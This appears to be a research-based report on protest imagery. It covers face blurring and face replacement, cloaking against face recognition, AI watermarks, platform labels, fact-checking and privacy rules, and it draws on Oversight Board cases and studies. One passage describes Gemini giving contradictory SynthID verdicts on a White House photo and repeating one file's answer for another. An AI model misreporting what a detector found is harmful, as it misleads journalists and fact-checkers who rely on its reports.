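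WITNESS also warned that some kinds of blurring can be reversed, although YouTube said it had made this extremely hard. The restoration experiments on damaged portraits support the warning. An opaque block is safer than a blur because it leaves no facial detail to restore.

Automatic blurring also misses faces. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images for training AI models. The program that downloads it blurs every face found by the SCRFD detector, unless the user switches blurring off. The researchers ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random samples. It reported faces in 1,445 samples where SCRFD had found none. The researchers checked these by eye and found real human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357 and no face in 234. From this they estimated that SCRFD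 had missed human faces in 100 to 119 million images in the whole collection.

The true number is probably higher, because both detectors can miss the same face. The estimate also leaves out images in which SCRFD found only some of the faces. Rekognition found more faces than SCRFD in about 3,000 samples, so roughly 1,500 were of this kind, and the researchers did not check them by hand. Many protest photographs would belong to this group, with most of the marchers' faces blurred but one left visible.

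In most of the images where SCRFD missed faces, those faces covered less than 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20. They were also darker on average than the faces it found. People at the back of a crowd or on a night march can appear both small and dark. Faces this small are hard to recognise, but dos Santos and colleagues showed that software can sometimes match even smaller ones. Anyone publishing a crowd picture therefore has to check it at full size after running the software.

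### What identifies a person without a face

By 2012, police had already prosecuted people in protest videos by analysing faces "and other clues", according to Greenemeier's *YouTube Promotes Anonymity with Face-Blurring Tool*. Clothes are the most obvious clue. A marcher whose face is blurred in one picture may appear in another photographer's picture wearing the same jacket, with their face visible. The Sedition Hunters collected pictures of rioters in this way. A tattoo is more revealing because it can link the marcher to a photograph from years earlier. A companion whose face is visible probably knows the marcher. The background shows where and sometimes when the picture was taken, so a searcher knows what other footage to check.

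These clues are much more powerful together, and even ordinary belongings can single someone out in a large crowd. Suppose that 10,000 people are on a march, one in 100 wears a yellow raincoat and one in 50 carries a bicycle helmet. If the two are unrelated, only about two people will have both.

Cameras and phones can store where a picture was taken and their owner's name as hidden data in the image file, and blurring faces does not remove this data. Hong and colleagues examined 5,000 images that carried location tags and found exact coordinates in 28.6% of them. About 6% of those also contained a full name. The name may be the photographer's rather than the protester's, but a photographer often knows who was there.

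### Replacing the face

A synthetic face looks more natural than a blur and preserves where the person was looking and roughly what they seemed to feel. *Reverse Personalization* (Kung, Varanka and Sebe, 2025) creates one with a diffusion model. The method first works out the noise from which the model could have generated the original photograph. It then regenerates the picture from that noise while steering the result away from the person's face embedding. This keeps the pose, the background and most of the expression.

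They compared their method with six others on portraits of 4,500 people from each of two public collections, although two of the older methods were tested on only one. They measured how often face recognition software still linked the new face to the original. One recogniser did so for 2.6% of the faces their method produced in the first collection and 4.8% in the second. The most protective method, NullFace, had rates of 0.5% and 0.8%, but its faces looked less realistic. The highest rate in the comparison was 24.1%.

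The rates also depend on the recognition software. In the group where the first program linked 24.1% of the faces, a second linked only 13.9%. Photographers cannot know which software an opponent will use, so the higher figure is the safer guide. If the rate of 4.8% held for a picture of 300 marchers, software could recognise about 14 of them. Kung and colleagues tested portraits rather than protest photographs. The small and half-turned faces in protest photographs are harder to replace well but also harder to match.

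Replacing a face can also change what a picture shows about an event. The software kept a person's apparent race in only 61% of portraits from one collection and 49% from the other, rising to 87% and 77% when it was given a written instruction to do so. In a photograph of police dragging a black marcher away, a white replacement face would falsify the evidence even if the photographer meant only to protect the marcher. A new face may also resemble a stranger by chance, as the invented face in Minneapolis resembled a gun shop owner, and the published rates do not count such matches. Viewers need to be told about the replacement because they would have no reason to suspect a good one.

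### Cloaking and the dispute over its tests

Cloaking leaves the face looking almost the same. Software calculates slight pixel changes that move the photograph's face embedding away from the person's real one, so that the similarity score falls below the threshold for a match. Researchers have reported that such methods work more than 90% of the time against recognisers they were not designed to defeat.

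Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, accept those measurements but argue that the tests did not resemble real face recognition. They surveyed 13 methods published since 2021. In most of the tests, the recogniser received the whole photograph or a roughly cropped face. A working system first straightens and crops the face. This changes the face's scale and the points at which the software samples the image, so a cloak calculated for one set of points can fail on another.

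To measure the difference, they put the same 1,000 cloaked portraits through both procedures. A standard method of calculating a cloak protected 54.8% of the faces in the old kind of test but only 24.4% after realistic straightening and cropping, a loss of 56% of its measured protection. The researchers' own earlier method, which concentrates the changes on the face, lost only 7%, falling from 92.9% to 86.0%. On three newer recognisers, the losses were far larger, at 90% to 98% for the standard method and 20% to 69% for their own. The result was similar for Face++, a commercial service, where the standard method's protection was 13%, compared with 72% in the old kind of test.

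Their second objection is that the thresholds were too low for whole photographs. Ten of the 13 methods used the same four thresholds, which date from 2021 and were supposed to produce false matches in 1% of comparisons between different people. With whole photographs, they produced false matches in 2.3% to 5.4% of these comparisons. Pictures of different people often have similar backgrounds and framing, which raises their similarity scores.

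This error made the old results look worse than they were for cloaks meant only to prevent a match, so correcting it widens the gap between the old tests and the realistic ones. For cloaks designed to make a face match someone else's, the error made the results look better. When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two such published methods, correcting the threshold cut their success rates from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

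Calculating the cloak for a straightened and cropped face can recover much of the lost protection. This raised protection from 24.4% to 74.6% for the standard method and from 86.0% to 98.2% for the researchers' own. On the newer recognisers, the improved versions reached 47.3% and 83.9%. The size of the loss is less certain than its direction, because the 56% figure fell to 36% when the researchers prepared the images differently while calculating the cloak.

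Even the improved cloaks are poorly suited to protest pictures. A photograph may stay online for years, and someone can later search for the face with recognition software that did not exist when the photographer cloaked it. Cloaking also does not stop an employer or classmate from recognising the protester, or a crowd from identifying them by comparing faces by eye.

### Replacing the whole picture

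Replacing the whole picture with a synthetic one removes the jacket, the companions and the street as well as the face. Archbold and colleagues did this for researchers who study protests through photographs. They trained an image generator on about 41,000 pictures, more than 11,000 of which showed protests. They used it to make one synthetic picture for each set of labels, such as "police", "fire" or "flag". They then trained a second model on the synthetic pictures to detect protests, estimate how violent they are and recognise ten features of the scene. They propose releasing only the second model.

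The model recognised most features slightly less well than one trained on the real photographs. It did much better than a model trained on real photographs with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit what anyone can learn about a single picture.

The researchers tested privacy by simulating an attack that tries to tell whether a particular photograph was in the original collection. With full access to the model, the attack scored 0.733, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.794 for a model trained directly on the real photographs. With access only to the model's answers, the attack was right 53.9% of the time instead of 62.1% at the stricter of two settings.

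The improvement against the stronger attack is small, whereas differential privacy made that attack no better than guessing. But the test may overstate how much both models leak. Half of the attacker's photographs came from the original collection and half from another one, so the attack may have relied partly on differences between the two collections. Archbold and colleagues state that their method "does not provide differential privacy guarantees" and that the risk grows with the number of pictures generated. They also did not rule out identifying a real person from the synthetic pictures.

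Such pictures may be good enough for counting how often flags or fires appear at protests, but they cannot show that a particular officer hit a particular marcher, because the people in them are not real.

### What hiding faces costs

Hiding faces also takes away some of a real picture's value as evidence. A tool that blurs every face in a video will blur the face of an officer with a baton. The BBC identified members of the Kenyan security forces from protesters' own footage, which would have been much harder if the protesters had blurred every face before anyone saved a copy. Blurring also hides expressions. In the genuine photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest, it would have protected nobody, since she was already named, and it would have removed the proof that the tears in the White House's version were fake.

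Photographers can avoid part of this drawback by blurring only the people at risk and storing the original safely. Investigators or a court could then examine the original, while the public sees the blurred copy. But WITNESS pointed out that police may also demand the original. A photographer who deletes it protects the marchers from that demand but loses the best evidence against a claim that the footage is fake.

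### Amnesty Norway's pictures of Colombia

In April 2023 Amnesty International's Norwegian branch avoided real faces by posting three AI-generated images on Twitter. The images marked two years since the start of Colombia's National Strike, a wave of protests that began over a proposed tax increase. One showed police hauling away a woman draped in a Colombian flag. The Deccan Herald's *Amnesty retracts AI-generated images of 2021 Colombian protests after backlash* cites a United Nations count of 44 civilians killed during about three months of unrest.

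Amnesty told Gizmodo that it wanted to show the abuses "without endangering anyone who was present". Many protesters had covered their faces because they feared the security forces, and the Colombian authorities were prosecuting some of those who had not. Many of the alleged abuses had also happened in the dark, after the security forces cut off the electricity. Amnesty said it had consulted partner organisations in Colombia. Each picture carried a small note that AI had produced it.

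Vice's *Amnesty Uses Warped, AI-Generated Images to Portray Police Brutality in Colombia* (2023) pointed out that the pictures had the stripes of the flag in the wrong order, distorted faces and hands, and gibberish for the officers' names. Amnesty replied that it had left the imperfections in so that nobody would mistake the pictures for photographs. That aim was reasonable, but a drawing would have achieved it without these errors.

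Sam Gregory, who leads WITNESS, made a more serious objection. He told Gizmodo that activists around the world already face claims that their real footage is fake, which forces them to "prove real". A large organisation that illustrates real abuses with invented pictures makes such claims easier to believe, which harms smaller local groups. Jumbert (2024) likewise argues in *The AI Dilemma* that charities put public trust in what is real at stake when they use such images. Nobody seems to have measured whether Amnesty's pictures led anyone to doubt genuine footage from Colombia, so the harm is plausible but unproven.

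Amnesty's fear for the protesters was justified, but it had other ways to protect them. The same series of posts included an interview with Leidy Cadena Torres, a political scientist who lost an eye during the protests and later sought asylum in Norway. She had spoken openly, so Amnesty could have used a picture of her, which would have shown a real person's injury. It could also have published photographs with the faces covered.

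Amnesty withdrew the images within days. The written notice on each one was accurate, but it was in the corner, where anyone who copied the image could crop it out.

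## Labels, watermarks and fact-checks on platforms

A platform can attach a label outside the picture, show the post to fewer people or delete it, and these measures are more durable than a notice printed on the picture. Its software or users must first notice the post, and then somebody usually has to review it, but many misleading posts are never reviewed.

### How a Serbian protest passed for a pro-Duterte rally

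In March 2025 the Philippines' former president, Rodrigo Duterte, arrived in the Netherlands to face charges of crimes against humanity at the International Criminal Court. A few days later, a Facebook user posted footage of a Serbian protest, in which the crowd carried a Serbian flag, as a rally of Duterte's supporters in the Netherlands. Somebody had added the word "Netherland", a recording of people chanting "Duterte!", and "Bayan Ko", a patriotic song that Filipinos had sung at protests against martial law in the 1980s.

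The case eventually reached the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts. According to the Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* (November 2025), a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to be false or break a rule, flagged the video as possible misinformation. Meta temporarily showed it lower in the feeds of users outside the United States and added it to a queue of posts that independent fact-checkers can choose to review. Posts leave this queue after seven days because they get most of their views in the first few. The fact-checkers had too many posts to review and never reached this one, which got about 100,000 views.

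Another user reshared the video, and someone reported the reshared post. Meta closed the report without taking action. The person who reported the post appealed, but a human reviewer left it up, so that person took the case to the Board. Meta then put the post back in the queue, and again nobody rated it.

Three Philippine fact-checking organisations had already rated similar videos false. Meta can copy a rating from one post to another only if the two are identical or near-identical in the part rated false. The fact-checker specifies whether that part is the video, the audio, the caption or a combination, and software searches for matching posts. Meta defines near-identical posts as those that have "minor variations in formatting or overlay text" and make the same debunked claim. The fact-checkers had objected to the pairing of Serbian footage with pro-Duterte chants. The videos they rated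 did not include "Bayan Ko", so the software did not treat this one as a match.

The Board considered the song a minor variation, since the video still made the same false claim. But it accepted that software may be unable to make this judgement for millions of posts. If the software ignored the soundtrack, it could also mark as false a journalist's video that plays the footage and explains what is wrong with it. Strict matching avoids this but lets someone escape a rating by changing the music.

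The Board agreed with Meta that the post should stay up. Meta deletes misinformation that could contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with voting or a census, and this video did neither. But the Board said Meta should have marked the post as urgent for fact-checkers and given it a warning label.

### Meta's three labels

Meta has three labels for digitally generated or altered content. "AI Info" means that Meta has detected a standard AI signal in an image or that the user has disclosed the use of AI. "High-Risk" is for realistic, digitally created or altered content that is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important. "High-Risk AI" is for the same kind of content when there are also reliable signs that AI was involved. Only Meta's internal policy teams can apply the two High-Risk labels, so ordinary moderators have to refer posts to them.

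The Board chose "High-Risk" for the Duterte video because someone had altered its sound and text but there was no evidence that AI was used. The label would not have directly reduced the video's reach, but users who tried to share it would have seen a pop-up warning that it might be digitally altered, and some might have decided not to share it.

A fact-checker's rating has stronger consequences. Meta may show posts rated "False", "Altered" or "Partly False" to fewer people, stop recommending them and refuse to run them as advertisements. But fact-checkers are not allowed to rate a picture as inauthentic if it already has one of Meta's AI labels, although they can still rate a separate false claim in the post. An AI label on a fabricated picture of a riot could therefore prevent a rating that would have reduced its reach. The fact-checking programme also excludes opinion, as well as speech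 from politicians, some of whom shared the fakes of the French protests.

Meta told the Board that nobody had referred the Duterte video to its policy teams. By the time they examined it, the post was more than two months old and no longer spreading. Meta also argued that the video had appeared two months before the Philippine midterm elections, which left enough time for others to correct it. The Board replied that the arrest of a former head of state was itself a critical event. It asked Meta to explain publicly when it uses each label, and to give fact-checkers a separate queue of posts that resemble ones they have already rated.

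In its response, updated on 6 February 2026, Meta classed both recommendations as work it already does. Meta's *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025) says the public rules already cover the labels, and that a critical event is only one of the factors it considers. The company promised more detailed guidance, but only for its own staff. Without public criteria, someone who finds an unlabelled fake of a protest cannot tell whether Meta overlooked it or decided it did not qualify. Meta also said fact-checkers already have a tool for finding similar posts. If they had it in March 2025, either it did not show them this post or they had no time to review it.

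### The war video

The Board's next case, about an AI-generated video, showed the same weaknesses. In June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted a video of ruined buildings and presented it as live footage from the Israeli city of Haifa. In March 2026, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up without a "High-Risk AI" label (*Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*).

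The video had more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but according to the Oversight Board, Meta's systems never sent it to a human reviewer. A classifier put it in the fact-checkers' queue on the day it appeared, but none of them rated it, although AFP had already exposed a very similar video. Meta treated the war as a priority for fact-checking, which it had not done for Duterte's arrest, but this did not affect the post. Meta investigated the page only after the Board asked about it, then disabled three accounts for violations including misrepresented identity and engagement abuse, which removed the page and the video.

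At the time, Meta could automatically add the "AI Info" label only to still images, so a video got the label only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI or the policy team stepped in. A page pretending to report live from Haifa would not have disclosed it. The Board asked for separate rules on AI-generated content, better detection and much more frequent use of the High-Risk labels. Some of its members also wanted Meta to reduce the reach of posts with those labels.

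Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* reports that Meta welcomed the decision and said it would act on identical content "in the same context" where feasible. The Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* reports that on 8 May Meta declined to write separate rules.

### Who writes the hidden signal, and who can read it

Platforms can label AI content without relying on the uploader's honesty if the tool that made it left a signal. To add an invisible watermark, for example, the tool changes the image's pixels too slightly for people to see, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. SynthID, the watermark found in several of the French fakes, can survive screenshots, resizing and compression, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

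A provenance record is data attached to an image file. The most widely used standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose records are called Content Credentials. The camera or editing program writes and signs an entry about what it did, and anyone with suitable software can read the record and check the signature. A screenshot creates a new file without the record.

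Provenance records are also useful for real photographs, because a camera can sign a picture when taking it. A signed date could expose old protest footage passed off as new. But a record may include the author's name, so a photographer who fears the police may have good reason to remove it. The signature confirms who made the entries in the record, but does not prove that the caption on a social media post is true.

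Detectors check for different marks. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that Gemini checks for SynthID marks from Google's own models and reads Content Credentials. OpenAI has added SynthID to its images since May 2026, but checking them requires OpenAI's separate website. If Gemini finds no mark, someone may still have made the picture with ChatGPT or with a tool that adds no watermark.

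A missing watermark is still weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose a viewer thinks a protest picture is equally likely to be real or AI-generated, and that a detector would find a watermark in 60% of AI-generated pictures and in no real ones. If it finds none, the chance that the picture is AI-generated falls from 50% to 29%:

0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

These figures are invented. Someone who wanted to deceive people would probably choose a tool without a watermark, which would make a negative result even weaker evidence. A missing provenance record is weaker still, since most genuine photographs online do not have one.

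### Three answers about one photograph

The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes how journalists used Gemini on 22 January 2026 to check the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears. They uploaded the picture, a cropped copy and the original photograph that Kristi Noem had posted. Gemini's first answer, which cited SynthID, was that Google AI had probably made or modified the White House picture and the cropped copy, and that Noem's photograph appeared to be the original. The Intercept published this as a finding.

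Google could not reproduce the result and asked the journalists to try again. The second answer called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as stoic, although it showed her crying. Less than an hour later, a third answer cited SynthID again and said that the image was not made with Google AI, though another company's tool might have been involved.

The second answer did not mention SynthID, so Gemini may not have run the detector and may have only described the picture, incorrectly. In the first and third answers, Gemini claimed to report a SynthID result, and at least one of those answers must be wrong. The Intercept had not kept the exact wording of its first question, and Google never explained the discrepancy. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the detector failed or the chatbot misreported its result.

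Fact-checkers later found a fault of the second kind. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes a test in which Lead Stories used an AI-generated image of a robot, a photograph of a real man and a short video of each. When the testers uploaded two files in the same chat, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file for the second. Someone who checked a real photograph and then a fake could therefore have concluded that neither had the watermark. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm this. The fault does not obviously explain what happened in January, when Gemini distinguished between the files in its first answer.

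Watermarks proved more useful during the French protests, when other evidence supported the detectors' findings on the pictures of the elderly couple and the Pink Panther. In the White House case, Noem's photograph showed that the image had been altered, regardless of Gemini's answer. A watermark result matters most when there is no original for comparison and nobody admits making the picture, but errors are also hardest to catch in those cases.

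### What four platforms label

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI-generated content. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, uploaded them to the four platforms in September 2026, and checked for automatic labels a day later. They also collected 10,722 public posts to see how prominently each platform displays its labels.

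| Platform | Must users disclose realistic AI content? | Test uploads labelled | AI labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Yes, for video and audio but not images | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | Yes | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | No | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | Yes | 5 of 8 | 82% |

Together, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried a signal that free tools could detect. TikTok and YouTube labelled nothing from OpenAI, and YouTube also did not label a video from Grok. The results are better than in an earlier test in 2026, when Instagram labelled 14% of uploads, though that test used fewer AI tools. Instagram also labelled six of the eight test videos, so Meta's automatic labels no longer seem to be limited to still images.

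The test files came straight from the AI tools, whereas a viral protest picture has often passed through several accounts. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, they found that the platforms had stripped out most of the provenance data, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools can read had survived. The missing data may help explain why copies of the elderly couple's picture spread on X without the AI flag that appeared on the first post. X does not disclose how it detects AI content, but if it checks only for data attached to the file, it would miss a copy that had lost that data, even if the watermark remained.

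Labels were less common on the posts people actually see. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 of the collected posts by eye. They identified 43 realistic fakes among the posts found through searches on subjects such as war, floods and Trump, and only 14 of these fakes (33%) had a platform label. With so few fakes, the true share could plausibly be from about 20% to 48%. The fakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The sample did not focus on protests, and the researchers counted only fakes they could recognise, so the most convincing ones may be missing.

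YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026, and a larger share of the videos uploaded that summer had labels. The system may detect more than hidden signals, since YouTube labelled a test video that had only a visible logo. Uploaders can remove a label the system applied, but not one based on a more reliable signal. They can therefore correct a mistaken label on real footage, but they can also remove a correct label from a fake.

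European law is pushing platforms and AI companies towards more labelling. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required AI tools to mark their output in a machine-readable form, with four extra months for tools already on the market. It also requires people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose this, but exempts private individuals acting in a personal capacity. That exemption probably covers many of those who share fake protest pictures. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels as one measure the largest platforms can take against serious risks, but doesn't make them compulsory.

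None of these systems would have identified the Duterte video as relabelled footage. Real footage from Serbia has no AI watermark, and someone has to recognise the place to expose the false label.

### Community Notes and professional fact-checkers

In the United States, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in 2025 and adopted Community Notes, a system developed by Twitter, now X. Volunteers write a short correction under a post and other volunteers rate it. A simple majority is not enough to publish it. X's published algorithm looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, and its basic model predicts each rating like this:

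rating ≈ μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ reflects how generous the rater usually is. The product fᵤ · fₙ measures how closely the rater's viewpoint matches the note's, and iₙ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint. X generally shows a note only if iₙ reaches about 0.4. If only opponents of a march like a note about it, fᵤ · fₙ accounts for their high ratings, so iₙ stays low and the note stays hidden. This makes it harder for one side to use notes to attack the other, but a correct note about a divisive protest may never appear.

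In 2025, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined 1.76 million Community Notes on X and found that more than 90% were never published. Those that were published took an average of 14 days to appear that year, down from more than 100 in 2022. A few very slow notes can raise such an average, so a typical note on a viral post may appear sooner. X did attach a note to the White House picture.

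Published Community Notes reduce sharing, but often appear too late to prevent most of it. In *Community Notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues compared posts that received notes with similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life. If the effect was similar across posts, roughly three quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared.

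Professional fact-checkers also miss most posts and are often late. In France, Full Fact published its check of the Pink Panther video on 23 October, six days after the video appeared. But professionals can do work that volunteers rarely have time for, such as phoning the maker of a picture. Once they rate a post, Meta's software can apply the rating to exact copies.

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with about 14,000 participants. Warnings from professional fact-checkers reduced belief in false posts by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. These figures don't establish whether notes or professional warnings work better, because the notes study measured real reposts and the experiments measured what people said they would do. No study appears to have compared the two systems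 on the same protest pictures.

Notes also depend partly on professional fact-checking. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Borenstein, Warren and colleagues found that notes cite fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had suggested. Notes were most likely to cite them when the claim was part of a wider false story, as many claims about protesters are. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks, volunteers may have fewer good sources to cite.

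Volunteers who write Community Notes on X sometimes notice AI in posts that don't mention it. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a study of five years of posts with Community Notes, in which 11% of the notes referred to AI but only 1% of the posts' captions did.

### What labels do to belief

Labeling AI-generated images slightly lowers belief in the false claims they accompany. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed social media posts to 1,354 people in Europe and the United States. The posts paired true or false claims with real or AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. When a false claim came with an AI-generated image, participants judged it false 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it did not.

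Labelling some posts also made participants more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

That is a particular problem for misattributed protest footage. The Serbian crowd was real, so a viewer used to seeing AI labels might have been reassured by the lack of one. A "High-Risk" label would have avoided this because it covers any digital alteration, but it would not apply to an old video with only its caption changed. The experiment avoided clearly partisan posts, and people with strong feelings about a protest may pay less attention to any label.

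Other studies suggest that reducing belief in a post does not necessarily reduce sharing. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on text with a representative sample of British adults and found that they had limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites research by Wittenberg and colleagues in which a label saying only that AI made the content had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. Labels warning that a post could mislead were better at discouraging sharing. Someone who shares a fake image of a riot because it supports their opinion of the marchers may not care how it was made.

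LeeYouk also tested a feed where uploaders mark the areas of a picture they changed with AI, and viewers can blur those areas. Such a label would suit altered protest photographs better than a general "AI" label, because it could show, for example, that fake tears were added to a photograph of a real street. But it depends on the uploader's honesty, and the test involved only 15 creators and 15 viewers.

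Deepfake videos can influence viewers even after a clear warning. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a fake video in which a fictional official admits taking a bribe. With no warning, 86.5% of viewers judged him guilty on the basis of the video. Among viewers warned beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake, 47.1% still did. In a control group that watched a version with the confession obscured, the figure was 10.4%. Many of those who accepted that the video was fake relied on it anyway. However, because the official was fictional, some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story.

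Clark and Lewandowsky also put the same warning on a genuine recording of an actor playing the official. The share of viewers who judged him guilty on the basis of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A general reminder that deepfakes exist made viewers of the genuine recording less sure of his guilt, but no more likely to call the video fake. Wrongly labelling a real video of police beating a demonstrator could therefore make some viewers doubt the beating, and so could a vague warning about AI above every protest video.

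## Rules against exposing people, and limits on face search and image editing

Labels and fact-checks don't protect a demonstrator whose photograph and name are both genuine. The masked woman was at the New York rally, and the name her opponents posted was probably hers, so a fact-checker would have found little to correct. A check might even have helped her opponents by confirming that they had the right person. Because misinformation rules cover only false or misleading posts, someone exposed by a true post has to rely on rules about privacy, harassment and threats.

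### What platforms treat as private

Platforms mostly define private information as details that help someone find, impersonate or steal from a person. Meta's *Privacy Violations* policy covers identity numbers, contact details, home addresses, and medical and financial records, but not names, faces or employers. Its rules are strictest for homes, where even naming the street is a violation if the post is about organising a protest against the resident.

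X's *Private Content* (2024) explicitly excludes names, workplaces, places of education and accusations from private information. A post that names a marcher and her employer and calls her a terrorist sympathiser therefore reveals nothing that X treats as private.

TikTok gives more weight to motive. Its September 2025 guidelines defined doxing as publishing personal information, or threatening to, "with malicious intent", which TikTok judged from signs such as captions and hashtags. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, also lists a TikTok ban on sharing personal information in ways that could help with stalking, identity theft or fraud. TikTok was due to replace these guidelines on 24 September 2026, according to another tracker, Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026).

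YouTube accepts privacy complaints from people whose image or full name appears without their permission, even if the video reveals nothing else about them. It also accepts complaints about realistic AI-altered or AI-generated likenesses, sexual or not. YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* ban posting home addresses and other non-public details.

| Platform | A marcher's name and face | Organised harassment |
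|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not private information; adults in the US have no privacy route to remove an ordinary photograph | Meta said in 2021 that it would remove mass attacks on people at high risk, such as dissidents |
| X | Name not private; photograph removable if the marcher reports it and no exception applies | Users may not urge others to harass someone |
| TikTok (2025 rules) | Doxing if someone posts personal information with malicious intent | Users may not incite harassment or promote coordinated abuse |
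| YouTube | Both removable on the marcher's complaint, weighed against newsworthiness | Users may not encourage coordinated abuse on YouTube or elsewhere |

Pictures of protests often fall outside these rules because protests are public and newsworthy. X makes exceptions for pictures that are publicly available, in the public interest or part of an eyewitness account of a developing event, and a photograph of a march may meet all three. YouTube also considers newsworthiness, and a fleeting appearance in a crowd probably does not count as identifying someone. YouTube normally requires the person in the video to file the complaint, so a colleague who sees it first usually cannot.

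Meta may also remove an adult's photograph if that person reports it from outside the United States and local law may give them a right to removal. The New York marcher could not have requested removal on this ground from home.

X protects the identities of its anonymous users, including pictures of them. This protection therefore covers a marcher who posts on X under a pseudonym, but not a masked marcher without an account.

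The harassment rules mostly apply when somebody encourages the abuse. But hundreds of people may see a name and each send one insulting message without being asked. Meta's policy on mass attacks fits this situation better, because Meta said it would apply even when no single post broke a rule. However, the policy covers people at high risk, and an ordinary marcher may not count as one.

Closing the gap completely would also do harm, because a ban on posting anyone's name and face from a protest without consent would shield a police officer filmed beating a marcher from being identified. A narrower rule could cover only private individuals whom a post exposes to harm, but moderators would then have to judge the danger, often from a picture and a line of text.

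### The bloodied portrait in Peru

Meta's staff had to make such a judgement about a Facebook post from July 2024. It showed the leader of a Peruvian human rights organisation with blood running down her face. Someone had altered her professional headshot, probably with AI. The caption accused non-governmental organisations of financial wrongdoing and of encouraging violent protests. People were demonstrating against the government in Lima on the day of the post, which had about 1,000 views.

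According to the Oversight Board's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*, a moderator found no violation when a user reported the post, and Meta automatically closed the user's appeal. One of Meta's Trusted Partners, which are outside organisations that warn it about dangerous content, then reported the post as well. Meta disabled the account that had posted it, but only because its owner had several accounts under the same or similar names. When the Board took the case, Meta examined the picture again and still found no violation.

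Meta's rule on veiled threats requires both a "threat signal", such as a coded statement made in retaliation, and a "context signal", such as local experts confirming that the post could lead to imminent violence. Meta argued that the picture was political criticism and meant that the woman had "blood on her hands". It pointed out that she looked calm, was smiling slightly, and had no visible wound.

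The Board unanimously rejected this reading in May 2025. The woman was smiling because the original was a headshot of her smiling, and her hands were not in the picture. The blood ran from one side of her head, as it would from a head wound. The Board found the context signal in the record of La Resistencia, the poster's right-wing group. The group had attacked human rights organisations after making similar accusations, and people at one of its gatherings had shouted "you will die" at staff in a media office.

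The Board's reading of the picture is more convincing than Meta's, but Meta's concern for political speech was legitimate, since cartoonists often draw politicians with blood on them. The picture was a threat in large part because the user who posted it was connected to a violent group. The Board would have had a harder decision if an unknown critic had posted it.

By the time of the ruling, the original post had disappeared along with the account. Accounts linked to the same user had reportedly reposted the picture, so the Board told Meta to remove identical copies unless people were sharing them to condemn the threat or raise awareness.

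The case also exposed a weakness in Meta's enforcement. Only specialist teams may apply the rule on veiled threats, and the moderator who first saw the post could not send it to them. Meta doesn't count how many posts it reviews for veiled threats, so the Board could not tell how many threats Meta misses. The Board asked for an annual assessment of missed threats and wrongly removed political speech.

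Even perfect enforcement would not have helped the New York marcher, because a plain photograph with a true name and no hint of violence contains no threat signal.

### The torn passport

A strict privacy rule can also restrict a protest. In August 2025 a Russian activist living in Germany, who had been convicted of treason in Russia and freed in a prisoner swap, invited the press to watch him destroy his Russian passport. He tore it up, reportedly saying he was ashamed of Russia. A German news agency posted a photograph of the torn passport on Facebook with his personal details visible.

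Meta bans posts that show passport numbers, even when people post their own. Several moderators found that a picture from a major news outlet broke this rule. Because of its source, Meta sent the picture to specialists, who left it up under an exemption for newsworthy posts. Meta then asked its Oversight Board whether the rule should be more flexible. In *Passport Biodata Shown in News Reporting* (2026), Meta describes the case as a conflict between privacy and people's ability to speak.

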